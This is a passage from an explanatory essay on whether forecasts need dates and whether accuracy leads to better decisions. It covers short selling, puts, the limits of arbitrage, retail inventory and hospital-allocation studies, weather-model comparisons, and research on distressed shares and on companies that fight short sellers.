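The chance that the price doubles before the collapse is now 71%. The short seller has a 29% chance of gaining 100 and otherwise loses 100, so he loses about 41 on average. Fees of 3% a year add another 25 to his average loss, because the share is likely to survive longer and its price will be higher.

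"This company will fail" is equally true at a hazard rate of 5% or 20%, so neither investor can decide what to do from that statement alone. The owner, for example, should sell at one rate and hold at the other. The statement would be enough only for a short seller who paid no fees and had unlimited collateral. He would eventually gain 100 at any hazard rate, though he might first have to hold the position through a rise in the price to 1,000 or more.

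The forecast "this share is worth less than its price" is more useful to the owner than to a short seller, because the owner can act on it without a date, by selling at once. It still requires a rough judgement about timing, because in this model the share is overpriced only if the collapse is likelier in each year than the price implies. An analyst can often make that judgement without being able to name the year. For a short sale to be worthwhile, the hazard rate must exceed the market-implied rate by more than the borrow fee, and even then the short seller has a one-in-four chance of losing 100 before the collapse.

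### Buying puts instead

A put option removes the danger of a margin call. Suppose a trader buys the right to sell the share at 100 at any time in the next year. If the share collapses during the year, she receives 100. If it doesn't, the price will have risen and the put will expire worthless. At the market's hazard rate of 10%, the put should cost 9.5, which is the probability of a collapse during the year multiplied by 100. At the true rate of 20%, it is worth about 18.

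This is a good bet because she pays about half of what the put is worth, but 82% of the time she loses everything she paid. If she buys a new one-year put each time the last one expires, always with the right to sell at 100, there is a 37% chance that the first five pay nothing, at a total cost of 48. If she stops after five puts or at the collapse, whichever comes first, she gains 30 on average. Ten puts would cost 95 in total, so a collapse during the tenth would leave her almost no profit. There is a 14% chance that the share would not collapse before all ten expired.

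The comparison with the short position isn't quite fair, however, because real put prices include the borrow fee. The dealer who sells the put would lose heavily in a collapse, so he protects himself by shorting the share, and he passes on what he pays to borrow it. If *f* is the yearly fee, the price of a one-year put becomes

100 × (1 − e^(−(0.1 + *f*)))

At a fee of 3%, the put costs 12.2, and the trader still has a good bet. At 10%, it costs 18.1, exactly what it is worth, so she breaks even at the same fee as the short seller. At 15%, it costs 22.1, and she loses 4 on average. A put limits her loss and gives her a fixed deadline, but she still bears the cost of borrowing the share.

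### Taking smaller positions

The economics blog EconLog (2009) proposed shorting a small, fixed amount each year as a simpler way to survive being early. In its example, an investor has $100,000 and is nearly certain that a market now at 100 will one day fall to its true value of 50. Each year it has an even chance of rising by 20% or falling to 50. If he shorts $100,000 every year, five rises in a row will bankrupt him. If he shorts $10,000 every year, he loses $2,000 after each rise, so it would take fifty rises in a row to bankrupt him. When the market falls, he gains $5,000 on that year's short if it is the first year and $6,528 if it is the third.

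Readers who replied pointed out that a short seller still needs collateral and can lose the borrowed shares to a recall. One reader thought the warning that markets can stay irrational longer than an investor can stay solvent was overstated, because anyone who owns shares can move the money into cash and wait as long as they like. The owner in the hazard model can wait in the same way.

EconLog is right that a short seller can make up for not knowing the date by betting less. In the hazard model, suppose he buys back a little of the share each day to keep his short position at 100 as the price rises. He then loses 10 a year until the collapse, when he gains 100. If the true hazard rate is 20%, the average wait is five years, so he gains 50 on average before fees. If he starts with 1,000, he could cover these losses for 100 years.

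But if the true hazard rate is 5%, the average wait is twenty years, and he loses 200 on the way to a gain of 100. A small position protects him from an unlucky delay but not from misjudging the average wait. The EconLog post acknowledges that the strategy fails if short selling has a negative expected payoff. A short seller therefore needs a good estimate of the hazard rate, though not strictly a date. The less accurate the estimate, the smaller his position should be.

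### Clients who leave too early

A professional short seller may have to close his position before the price falls, even if he meets his broker's collateral requirements, because most of the money he manages belongs to other people, who can withdraw it. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this problem. *Arbitrage* means buying an asset and selling the same or a very similar one at a higher price. In textbooks, it requires no money and involves no risk.

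"The Limits of Arbitrage" starts with an example of arbitrage that requires capital and involves risk. Two nearly identical contracts to deliver German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the first, sells the second, and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If both prices move to 242,500, she collects 2,500 marks from each exchange. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, she must immediately pay another 5,000 marks. She will still make money eventually if she can find the cash to keep her position open.

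Suppose the money comes from clients who don't understand the trade and see only that she has lost 5,000 marks. They can't tell whether she was unlucky or is bad at her job, so they may reasonably take some of their money out. Shleifer and Vishny call this *performance-based arbitrage*. The trade has just become more attractive, because the gap between the prices has doubled, so managers can have the least money when their opportunities are best.

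They illustrate the effect with an asset that is certain to be worth 100 in the third of three periods. In the first period, nervous sellers have pushed its price down to 90, even though fund managers have invested the entire 20 they control. In the second, the sellers become more nervous and the price falls. Clients then withdraw money, so the managers have to sell some of their holdings, which pushes the price down further.

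| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the asset | 90 | 76.4 |
| Money under management | 20 | 16.4 |
| Certain gain from holding until the third period | 11% | 31% |

If the managers could have replaced what they lost, the price in the second period would have been 80. Managers who foresee the problem can keep some cash in reserve, and in this example they should if the chance of a further fall is more than 35%. They then do less to correct the price in the first period, which is one reason mispricing can last.

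The same pressure would hurt the short seller in the hazard model. Suppose his clients withdraw their money once he has lost 35, which happens after three years. This forces him to close his position 55% of the time and cuts his average profit before fees from 50 to 26. His forecast is no worse than before, but it has less time to come true.

Funds can protect themselves by restricting withdrawals. Shleifer and Vishny mention hedge funds that lock up clients' money for one to three years, but point out that clients dislike being stuck with a bad manager. They also expect established funds to suffer less than new ones, since clients who have seen years of good results are slower to leave after a loss. The lecture notes *Limits of Arbitrage* (Franzoni, 2026) cover their theory alongside later models of how traders behave when they know a price is wrong.

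### Long positions that run out of time

The managers in Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example hold a long position in an underpriced asset, and they still run out of time. Shleifer and Vishny report that something similar happened with American commercial bank shares in 1990 and 1991. As prices fell sharply, many investors who specialised in cheap shares bought heavily. Prices kept falling, and many of these investors lost most of the money they managed and had to sell. Bank shares then produced very high returns, but many of the funds hadn't lasted long enough to benefit.

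Borrowing creates the same danger for private investors. The SEC's *Understanding Margin Accounts* warns about the risks of buying securities with borrowed money. Suppose someone buys $20,000 of shares with $10,000 of her own money and $10,000 from her broker, who requires her stake to stay above 25% of the shares' value. If the shares fall by a third, to $13,333, her stake falls to $3,333, exactly 25%. After any further fall, the broker can demand more money or sell the shares, so she may be right about what they are worth and still lose them before the price recovers.

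Even an investor who doesn't borrow needs some idea of timing when she chooses what to buy. Suppose a share is worth $100 and trades at $80. If the price reaches $100 in two years, she earns about 12% a year. If it takes ten years, she earns 2.3% a year and might have done better with a savings account. The hazard model leaves out this cost because its interest rate is zero. An owner deciding whether to sell an overpriced share doesn't have this problem, since she can use the money elsewhere as soon as she sells.

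Waiting is expensive for founders of new companies too. Suppose an idea is certain to work eventually, and the chance that its moment arrives is 10% a year. A founder with enough savings for three years has a 26% chance of still being in business when it arrives. With enough for nine years, her chance would be 59%. *Timing Technology* points out that a person can start only a few companies in a lifetime, so a run of failures can ruin her even if each attempt was a good bet on average. Joining somebody else's company is a similar gamble, with a few years of a career at stake.

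There is also no easy way to invest in the idea and wait. Gwern asks what someone could have done in 2000 if they had known that the founder of the most successful social network would be worth at least $10 billion by 2010. They could not have bought an index of social networks, and Facebook did not yet exist. The essay also gives the older example of the American car industry, which had 272 companies in 1909. Three came to dominate, and two of those later went bankrupt. An investor who foresaw how popular cars would become could still have lost everything by choosing the wrong manufacturer.

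These cases show that an investor needs a forecast with a date when waiting is expensive or when somebody else can end the position, whether the position is long or short. Nearly every short position meets both conditions. A long position meets either one only if the owner has borrowed money, manages other people's money, or has put in savings or years of work that she can't get back. An undated judgement works best for somebody who bought shares with her own money and doesn't need it urgently, because neither condition applies to her.

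### Decisions that can be changed later

How far ahead a forecast must reach also depends on whether its user can change her mind. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, studied this in a model with no financial market in it. In each period a decision-maker chooses a number *X*, such as how many drivers a delivery company should employ. The best number, θ, changes over time, and she doesn't know it in advance. Her cost in each period is

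½(*X* − θ)² + ½α(*X* − previous *X*)²

The first term is a penalty for having the wrong number of drivers, and the second is a penalty for changing that number. Because the change is squared, one large adjustment carries a bigger penalty than several small ones that add up to the same total. A higher α makes the penalty for adjustment larger. Each period, she receives new forecasts of θ for every future period.

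If adjustment is free, she needs to forecast only the current period, because she can change the number again in the next one. As α rises, she has to look further ahead. Her best choice is a weighted average of the number she already has and her forecasts. If she discounts each future period by 5% and α is 1, the weights are 39% on the number she has, 39% on the forecast for the current period and 14% on the forecast for the next period. If α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, the weights are 58%, 19% and 11%. The distant future also gets more of the remaining weight, but its weight is still small.

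They then asked which forecasts she would most like to improve, giving her a fixed total amount of forecast precision to divide between the near and distant future. In their main examples, she put most of it into the next four periods. Even when adjustment was very expensive, she put very little into anything more than ten periods away. Long-range forecasts could look much more valuable than short-range ones if they ignored the arrival of new forecasts. Including these updates removed most of that advantage, because a good short-range forecast can correct an earlier mistake in a long-range one.

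A shareholder can manage without a date partly because she can sell on any trading day at little cost, so she only needs to keep her assessment up to date. A short seller can also wait. Until he opens a position, he pays no fee and needs no collateral, so he doesn't have to know years in advance when the company will collapse. If an analyst in the hazard model could reliably warn him at the start of the year in which the collapse would come, he could ignore the share until then, buy a single put for 9.5 and receive 100. But such warnings are rarely reliable, and the put will cost far more once other traders have noticed the same signs.

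Some decisions can't be changed once they are made. The American Economic Association's article on this research, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), gives the example of farmers, who choose a crop at the start of the season and can't replace it two months later if the weather turns bad, so they need a forecast that covers the whole season. A founder who needs five years to build a product has the same problem, since a reliable warning one year ahead comes four years too late. An investment fund with many projects has more freedom. *Timing Technology* suggests that it could retry a promising but failed idea after two and a half years, then five, then ten, then twenty. The growing gaps limit the fund's losses if the idea never works, and the fund doesn't have to predict the right moment.

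Millner and Heyen's result depends on some assumptions that don't always hold for investors. In their model, having too many drivers costs exactly as much as having too few, and the decision-maker's choices don't affect the world. She also never runs out of money, even after a bad period, so she can always use the next forecast. A short seller whose broker has closed his position may have nothing left to invest when a better forecast arrives.

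## Does a more accurate forecast lead to better decisions?

The builder did better with forecaster B, the less accurate one, although people who judge forecasts by accuracy usually expect the more accurate forecaster to be more useful. That example is invented, so it can't show how often this happens. Several groups of researchers have looked for other cases by scoring the same forecasts on both their accuracy and the results of the decisions they would lead to.

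### Profits from interest-rate forecasts

Firms pay for professional economic forecasts even though a very simple model often does about as well by the usual measures of error. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, suggested that these measures may have little to do with the profit a firm can make from a forecast, and found only very weak relationships between the two. Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, explain that the forecasts were of interest rates on US Treasury bills, and that larger errors were often correlated with higher profits. Profits were significantly correlated with how often a forecast got the direction of change right.

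The direction of a forecast can matter more than the size of its error. Suppose an interest rate is 5% today and will be 5.1% next month. A forecaster who predicts no change is off by only 0.1 percentage points, but he gives a trader no reason to trade. A forecaster who predicts 5.5% is off by four times as much, but a trader who follows her will bet on a rise and make money. In an extreme example from the Economics Network's teaching materials, one forecast has an average squared error of 11 and another has 44,558, yet only the second passes a statistical test for skill at predicting direction.

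Directional accuracy isn't a complete guide to a forecast's value either. Dorfman and McIntosh simulated a year of daily trading in corn and soybean futures, using 1988 prices and artificial forecasts that were right a chosen percentage of the time. When the forecasts were right on 55% of days, they were worth about $6,400 to a soybean trader who hardly minded risk, but left a similar corn trader about $1,700 worse off. Trading costs were much the same for both crops, but soybean prices offered far more to gain. A 2015 study of 45 currency pairs, *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading*, also found that profit depended more on direction than on the size of the error, but noted that predicting the direction correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profit. For example, a trader who borrows one currency to hold another can be right about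 a 1% rise and still lose money if she pays 2% more in interest than she earns.

Dorfman and McIntosh also tested how a trader should choose between forecasters. They took quarterly forecasts of hog prices from an economic model, a statistical model and experts at the University of Missouri. In each quarter from 1977 to 1992, a simulated trader followed whichever source had the best record over the previous year. He made an average of $341 a quarter when he judged the records by squared error and $669 when he judged them by past profit. When he used a measure that also allowed for risk, he averaged between $669 and $911, depending on how much he disliked risk. But his profits varied by about $2,000 from quarter to quarter, so each average is uncertain by roughly $260, and luck could explain much of the difference between them.

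### Investors who chose their own positions

The simulated traders followed fixed rules, but in *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023), people decided for themselves how to use their forecasts. Every four weeks for nearly a year, starting in March 2022, teams estimated how 50 US stocks and 50 investment funds would rank by their returns, and chose long and short positions in them. The money invested was imaginary, but the prizes totalled $300,000. The organisers scored the forecasts for accuracy and the investments by their return divided by their risk. Across 138 teams, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04, which is practically zero.

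One likely reason is that no team was much more accurate than a forecaster who knew nothing. Only 11 teams beat the benchmarks for both forecasting and investing, and none of them improved on the benchmark forecast by more than 2.2%. The teams' positions also followed their forecasts only loosely. The organisers worked out which forecasts would have justified each team's positions, and these had an average correlation of 0.32 with the forecasts the team had submitted.

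The organisers then used a computer program to build new portfolios from the teams' forecasts that balanced expected return against risk. The table groups the forecasts by how well they matched what happened and gives the median return divided by risk for each group.

| Match between forecasts and returns | Team's own portfolio | Portfolio built from its forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Worst fifth | −1.4 | −3.2 |
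| Second-worst fifth | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Middle fifth | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second-best fifth | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Best fifth | 2.5 | 3.3 |

When the investments followed the forecasts closely, good forecasts did better and bad ones did worse, relative to the risk taken. The actual gains and losses were smaller because the new portfolios took much less risk. With the best fifth of forecasts, the new portfolios had a median return of 3.7%, compared with 16.5% for the teams' own portfolios. The pattern in the table is partly a result of how the organisers grouped the forecasts. They formed the groups after they knew the returns, and anyone who follows a forecast that turns out to be right will usually make money. An investor choosing a forecaster in advance would not have known which group that forecaster's forecasts would end up in.

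### Ordering stock for Walmart

Shops make the same kind of decision thousands of times a week, so they offer much more evidence than investors do. In 2020, entrants in the M5 competition predicted daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores and were judged only on accuracy. In *The last will be first, and the first last* (2021), Johann Robette added the ordering decision by simulating a store that orders stock once a week and receives it three days later. He chose the costs himself and took pack sizes from data on grocery stores. His company, Vekia, had developed its own cost-based measures of forecasts, so it had an interest in the result.

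Robette compared the 50 most accurate entries and 24 standard methods. The total cost of the orders ranged from $77,200 to $116,500, a difference equal to 1.4% of sales. The entry that ranked second for accuracy was the second most expensive of all 74 methods, while the cheapest ranked 21st for accuracy. The mismatch arose partly because the competition averaged errors over several levels, from Walmart's total sales down to one product in one store, while a store's orders depend only on the most detailed level. He also tried nine other measures of error and bias. Most of them tended to rank the cheaper methods higher, but still ranked some expensive ones highly.

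Robette (2023) extended the simulation in *Does Improved Forecast Accuracy Translate to Business Value?* According to an account on the website Demand Planning, a more accurate forecast made no difference to the order in 80% of the 9.4 million cases, often because stores must order whole packs. If a product comes in packs of 12, correcting a forecast from 4.4 to 4.3 will rarely change the order. The more accurate forecast saved money in 12.6% of cases and lost money in 7.3%, so when it changed the result, it made things worse more than a third of the time. Overall, the more accurate forecasts still saved money, with gains of $8,376 against losses of $3,251.

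Robette's cost assumptions help explain how a better forecast can lose money. Suppose a store buys a product for $2 and sells it for $4. Robette assumed that each missed sale costs the store half the profit, which is $1 here, and that storing an unsold item costs 0.19% of its purchase price per week, which is less than half a cent. If customers want 10 items, a store that predicted and ordered 8 loses $2. A store that predicted and ordered 13 pays about a cent a week to store the extra three, even though its forecast was less accurate. Because shortages cost so much more than storage, a store should prepare for unusually high sales, and knowing how high sales might go is more useful than a good estimate of the average. Robette did not include the cost of spoiled food, which would make ordering too much far more expensive.

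Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, used the same sales data to simulate several ordering policies and types of product. Accuracy mattered more when storage cost about as much as lost sales or more. When lost sales cost more than storage, the most accurate method was not always the best choice, especially for stores that reordered often and received stock quickly, and for products that sold only occasionally.

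Better forecasting methods can still be worth the money. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) judged seven methods on the M5 data by the cost of the stock decisions they led to. Two kinds of neural network significantly reduced costs compared with traditional statistical methods and met more of the demand from stock. The journal Foresight (2025) also reports that the furniture retailer Wayfair reduced its forecast errors and gained tens of millions of dollars. This example comes from real business decisions, but Wayfair had just won a prize for the impact of its forecasting, so it is hardly typical.

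In a later paper, *Forecast Desirability*, Robette (2024) recommends a *ceiling analysis*, which estimates how much a business could still gain from better forecasts. If even perfect forecasts of a product's sales would save only $5 a year, improving them isn't worth the time. The same reasoning set a limit of $194 per invoice on what the clothing supplier should pay. *When Better Forecasts Don't Help* (Robette and Warembourg, 2025), the sequel to the 2023 study, uses new simulations to suggest how a business can identify the products whose forecasts are most worth improving.

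### Sharing out hospital supplies

A public health agency with too few supplies for every region mainly needs to know which regions will need them most. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, designed an accuracy score for this decision. They assume the agency divides its supplies to minimize the unmet need it expects. To do this, it makes a shortage equally likely in every region, because otherwise it could reduce the expected unmet need by moving some supplies to a region where a shortage was more likely. The *allocation score* is the unmet need that results, minus the part that no allocation could have avoided, so a perfect score is 0.

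In one of their examples, a forecast leads the agency to send 2 of its 10 units to one region and 8 to another. The regions turn out to need 1 and 10, so the second is 2 units short. The total need was 11, so 1 unit of that shortage was unavoidable, and the score is the remaining 1. A forecast of twice as much need in both regions would have got the same score, because the agency would have divided its 10 units the same way. The two forecasts would usually get different scores on an ordinary measure of accuracy.

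Gerding and colleagues applied the score to real forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the US, made two weeks ahead during the winter of 2021–22. They imagined an agency with supplies for 15,000 patients. They also scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, a standard proper score for forecasts given as ranges. Lower is better on both scores. The table gives results for four of the ten models for 3 January 2022.

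| Model | Allocation score (rank) | Weighted interval score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 (1st) | 133 (4th) |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 (3rd) | 91 (1st) |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 (8th) | 102 (2nd) |
| UVA-Ensemble | 2,469 (10th) | 213 (10th) |

JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer to the true numbers in many states, but allocating resources based on them would have given too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, but they reflected the states' relative needs more accurately.

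The two scores agreed much better over a longer period. Among the nine models that submitted forecasts for 13 weeks in a row, the four most accurate were also the four best for allocation, though the most accurate model ranked fourth for allocation. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.8 for the whole period, compared with 0.3 for the single week.

Dividing the supplies in proportion to each state's population gave an average score of 464, better than eight of the nine models. The ninth, an ensemble of many teams' forecasts, did better, with 389. An agency that would otherwise have divided supplies by population would have gained nothing from the other eight models, however they ranked against each other.

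The study used an imaginary agency, and the forecasters didn't know that anyone would score them in this way. The score also leaves out fairness between regions. It doesn't account for any effect of supplies on how many people fall ill, so it suits ventilators better than vaccines. It is of little use for comparing forecasts when supplies are far above or below the total need, because any sensible division then works about equally well.

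### Frost, heat and wind power

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared two weather models on three decisions: ECMWF's ensemble, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, and ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. Each model produced 50 versions of every forecast for Europe in 2021, up to 15 days ahead. The main accuracy measure was the *continuous ranked probability score*, which adds up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds, such as temperatures below 0°C, below 1°C and so on.

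For each decision, Raeth and Ludwig wrote down what every action would cost in every kind of weather. They assumed that users would choose the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast. A fruit grower, for example, could protect his plants against frost or leave them uncovered. Raeth and Ludwig could represent many growers by varying the temperature that kills the plants and the cost of protecting them.

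They measured users' costs and tested for *decision calibration*, which means that the cost users expect from a forecast matches the cost they incur. If the forecasts lead a grower to expect an average cost of $40 a night but his costs average $60, they are not decision-calibrated for him. The forecasts can be wrong about warm nights and still pass this test, because he wouldn't protect his plants on those nights anyway. Decision calibration helps a user plan a budget, but like ordinary calibration, it doesn't make a forecast valuable, since a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of frost can pass the test.

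| Decision | Accuracy of the machine-learning model | Costs with the machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Frost protection, 15 days ahead | Similar | From 15% lower to 11% higher |
| Heat protection, 10 days ahead | Similar | Up to 9% lower at high temperatures |
| Wind power, 1 day ahead | Slightly worse | Slightly lower |

For frost, the machine-learning model was better for growers whose plants die only in severe cold and worse for growers whose plants are damaged in milder weather. An accuracy score that covers all temperatures can hide this difference, because the model's strengths at some temperatures cancel out its weaknesses at others. The wind-power company had to promise in advance how much electricity it would supply, with a penalty for falling short. The amount it promised depended on the whole range of wind speeds, which Raeth and Ludwig think is why the choice of model mattered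 less.

Raeth and Ludwig's results for decision calibration were similar to their results for costs, but are harder to interpret because they calculated the gap between expected and incurred cost for each forecast and then averaged the gaps. Suppose frost would cost a grower $100 and he leaves his plants uncovered when the chance of frost is 10%. He expects to lose $10 but loses either $0 or $100, so there is a gap every time, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. For this grower, the gap is $100 times the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is an improper score. The incurred costs don't have this problem, so they are the better evidence.

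The differences of 15% and 11% are also the largest among many combinations of temperature and cost, and they come from a single year. Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions for such decisions, so they invented plausible ones. They also checked the two models against different weather records, which could account for some of the differences.

### Training a model on the decision

If a model's users all face the same decision, its developers can train it to reduce the cost of that decision instead of its forecast errors. This is called *decision-focused training*. For each past case, a program calculates what a user would have done with the model's forecast and what that would have cost, then adjusts the model to lower the cost. Raeth and Ludwig suggest training weather models this way, using cost functions like theirs.

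The method helps most when a model can't learn everything. Suppose a small model can give only three different forecasts for the four weather patterns in the rain example. If its developers train it on the Brier score, it will learn to forecast as A did, because treating the two drier patterns alike adds the least error. Training it on the builder's costs instead will teach it to separate the 2% days from the 18% days, which is the distinction he needs.

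A small change in a forecast usually doesn't change the decision. In 80% of Robette's cases, even a different forecasting method made no difference. Costs alone would therefore often be no guide to which way to adjust the model, so developers usually use a smoother approximation of the cost.

More seriously, the model may become worse for everyone else. A model trained for the builder could end up forecasting as B did, which would raise the market trader's average cost from $32.50 to $35. The builder himself might need a new model if the price of covering his concrete changed. It is safer to train the model for accuracy and have a separate program use the costs to choose the action, as the organisers of M6 did when they built portfolios from the teams' forecasts. Many users can then share the same forecasts, and each can update their own costs.

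### When accuracy is a good guide

A forecaster who is nearly always close to the true probability can't do a user much harm. Suppose the true chance of an event is *q*, the forecast is *p*, and the user has a cost-loss ratio of *c* and a possible loss of *L*. The user makes the wrong decision only if *c* lies between *p* and *q*, and the mistake then costs him |*q* − *c*| × *L* on average. This is at most |*q* − *p*| × *L*, the forecast error multiplied by the possible loss.

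The clothing supplier insures a $10,000 invoice when the chance of non-payment is above 3%. If the true chance is 4%, a forecast of 10% leads him to insure, which is the right decision. A forecast of 2% is much closer to the truth but leads him to leave the invoice uninsured. This costs him $100 on average, the difference between an expected loss of $400 and a premium of $300. If a forecaster is never more than 2 percentage points from the truth, the supplier can't lose more than $200 per invoice on average by choosing her over anyone else. With a forecaster who is sometimes off by 20 points, he could lose as much as $2,000.

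A large difference in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the more accurate forecaster will be more useful, especially to somebody who faces many different decisions or buys forecasts for many users. In these studies, accuracy and usefulness conflicted mostly when the forecasters were about equally accurate, when the researchers studied one narrow decision or a single week, or when one kind of mistake cost far more than the other. A buyer in any of these situations should test the forecasters' past forecasts on his own decision and costs.

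The studies probably make such conflicts look more common than they are. Robette, Gerding and colleagues, and Raeth and Ludwig all argued for new ways to evaluate forecasts, and each method is useful only if it sometimes disagrees with the old ones. On the other hand, greater accuracy may be worth less to real users than a simulation suggests, because simulated users always act on the forecast. Real users often don't, as the M6 teams showed with their own forecasts.

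## Can a correct but undated judgement be turned into profit?

An investor who correctly judges that a company is weak can sell its shares, short them or buy puts on them. In the hazard model, selling paid whenever a collapse was more likely than the share price implied, while shorting and buying puts paid only if the fee for borrowing the shares was low enough. Finance researchers have tested such judgements on thousands of real companies, but mostly measured how the shares performed rather than what individual investors earned.

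### Do shares in weak companies do badly?

Campbell, Hilscher and Szilagyi (2008), in *In Search of Distress Risk*, found that shares in troubled companies earned investors less on average than shares in safer ones. They call this the *distress anomaly*, because investors might be expected to pay less for risky shares and so to earn more on them. They built a statistical model of the chance that a US company would fail, which they defined as going bankrupt, receiving a default rating or losing its stock exchange listing for financial reasons. They fitted it to about 1,600 failures between 1963 and 2003, using only public information, such as a company's profits, debts and cash, and the size, volatility and recent returns of its shares.

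Each January from 1981 to 2003, they sorted companies by estimated chance of failure and recorded how the shares then did compared with the market.

| Companies | Average chance of failing in a given month | Yearly return relative to the market |
|---|---|---|
| Safest 5% | 0.01% | +3.3% |
| Middle 20% | 0.04% | +0.6% |
| Riskiest 10% to 20% | 0.11% | −4.4% |
| Riskiest 5% to 10% | 0.19% | −8.0% |
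| Riskiest 1% to 5% | 0.34% | −6.8% |
| Riskiest 1% | 0.80% | −16.1% |

A 0.8% monthly chance of failure is about 9% a year, so even in the riskiest group most companies survived the year. On average, their shareholders would still have done much better by selling their shares and buying the whole market. To make that choice, they needed to know only that these companies were among the weakest, not which ones would fail or when.

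The averages are uncertain because these shares are volatile. Shares in the safest tenth of companies beat those in the riskiest tenth by 9.7% a year, which narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Most of the gap came from the late 1980s and late 1990s, and the pattern reversed in the study's last few years. Adjusting for risk widens the gap to 22.7% a year and makes it highly significant, because distressed companies tend to be small and sensitive to the market, and such shares usually earn more. But the adjusted figure depends on the risk model being right, so the smaller one is a safer guide for a shareholder. A follow-up paper, *Predicting Financial Distress and the Performance of Distressed Stocks* (Campbell, Hilscher and Szilagyi, 2011), extended the data to 2008 and found that distressed shares lagged safe ones by more when markets were volatile.

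The most discouraging result for short sellers is that the anomaly was largest among companies with unusually few institutional shareholders for their size. Among these companies, the safest fifth beat the riskiest fifth by 12.2% a year, compared with only 2.7% among companies with unusually many. Institutions are more likely than individuals to lend out their shares, so the shares most profitable to short were often the hardest to borrow, although owners could sell them without borrowing.

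### Companies that fight short sellers

Lamont (2012), in *Go Down Fighting*, studied companies that short sellers had already judged overpriced. His sample covers 266 US companies that publicly fought back on a total of 327 occasions between 1977 and 2002. Many accused short sellers of spreading lies. Others sued them, asked regulators to investigate them, or urged shareholders to stop lending their shares.

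Over the following twelve months, these companies' shares did worse than the market by an average of 2.34% a month, or about 25% over the year. After three years they were 42% behind. The monthly shortfall was largest at first and shrank slowly, so an owner who took several months to sell would still have avoided much of the loss. But the shares did worse than the market in only 59% of individual months, so a short seller who could hold the position only briefly could easily have been unlucky.

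Lamont concludes that owning shares in companies that fight short sellers is generally a bad idea, but that it is unclear whether the gains from shorting them exceed the costs. A short seller might have to pay lawyers as well as a fee to borrow the shares. Of the 36 companies that fought short sellers between April 1999 and September 2001, six were on D'Avolio's list of shares with very high borrow fees, compared with about one in 200 of all US shares. Those fees ranged from 10% to 79% a year. A short seller with a 25% gain would keep more than half of it after a 10% fee, but a 79% fee would turn it into a heavy loss.

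One of the companies was Solv-Ex, which said it could extract oil cheaply from tar-laden sand. Short sellers called it a fraud. In February 1996 the company suggested that shareholders ask their brokers for their share certificates, which would take the shares out of the lending market. The share price rose from $24.875 on 2 February to $35.375 on 21 February, but had fallen to $4.25 by July 1997, when the shares left the exchange. Solv-Ex went bankrupt that year, and a court ruled in 2000 that it had defrauded investors.

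Someone who shorted 1,000 shares on 2 February 1996 and held on until July 1997 would have made $20,625 before fees. But with the 150% initial deposit and 130% requirement from the earlier examples, his broker would have demanded another $8,675 within three weeks. If he couldn't pay and had to close the position, he would have lost $10,500, although he was right about the company.

Solv-Ex's price jump was not typical. In 24 cases where companies urged shareholders not to lend their shares, Lamont found that prices rose by an average of 4.6% relative to the market over about two weeks, too little to rule out chance.

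### Why people hold overpriced shares

Lamont also explains why investors might knowingly buy an overpriced share, using a model that Michael Harrison and David Kreps published in 1978. Suppose a share will eventually be worth either $300 or $100, with equal probability, so investors A and B both value it at $200. Some news will come out before then. A believes the news will show which value is correct, while B believes it will have no bearing on the value.

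A will be willing to pay $300 if the news is good, and B will still be willing to pay $200 if it is bad. When nobody can short the share, the more optimistic investor sets the price, so after the news it will be either $300 or $200. The average is $250, so both investors are willing to pay that today for a share they think is worth $200, each hoping to sell it to the other.

In this market, an owner who sells at $250 today can ignore the news. An owner who keeps the share needs good timing, because she does well if she sells after good news but loses $50 on average if she holds it to the end.

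### What short sellers know about timing

Some short sellers don't have to wait long, because they sell just before bad news. *What Do Short Sellers Know?* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2010) examined electronic short-sale orders on the New York Stock Exchange from October 2000 to September 2005, covering about 1,265 companies a day. Short sales made up about 14% of trading in the average share.

When short selling in a share over a week was one standard deviation above average, the share's return over the next two days was 0.038 percentage points a day lower than it would otherwise have been, equivalent to almost 10% a year. Over the next 20 trading days, the total shortfall was about 0.5%.

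The researchers then separated days with earnings announcements or changes in analysts' forecasts and recommendations from all other days. These news days made up 11.6% of the total but about 22% of the shortfall. The effect was strongest on days when an analyst changed a recommendation, at 0.15 percentage points, compared with 0.034 on days without news. Short selling also increased in the week before analysts downgraded a company.

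Boehmer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that short sellers and analysts draw the same conclusions from similar information. Some short sellers may also have learned of downgrades in advance, in which case their success is weak evidence that they judge companies well. Either way, part of their advantage comes from knowing roughly when a price will fall.

But most of the shortfall came on days without such news. Boehmer and colleagues also couldn't measure profits, because they could see when short sellers opened their positions but not when they closed them or what they paid to borrow the shares. Borrowing costs could easily wipe out a gain of 0.5% in a month.

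### What remains after borrow fees

Muravyev, Pearson and Pollet (2023), in *Anomalies and Their Short-Sale Costs*, used data on borrow fees to test this directly. They studied 162 *anomalies*, patterns in share returns that standard models of risk don't explain. For each one, an imaginary investor bought the tenth of shares expected to do best and shorted the tenth expected to do worst. The test covered July 2006 to December 2020, mostly after other researchers had discovered the patterns.

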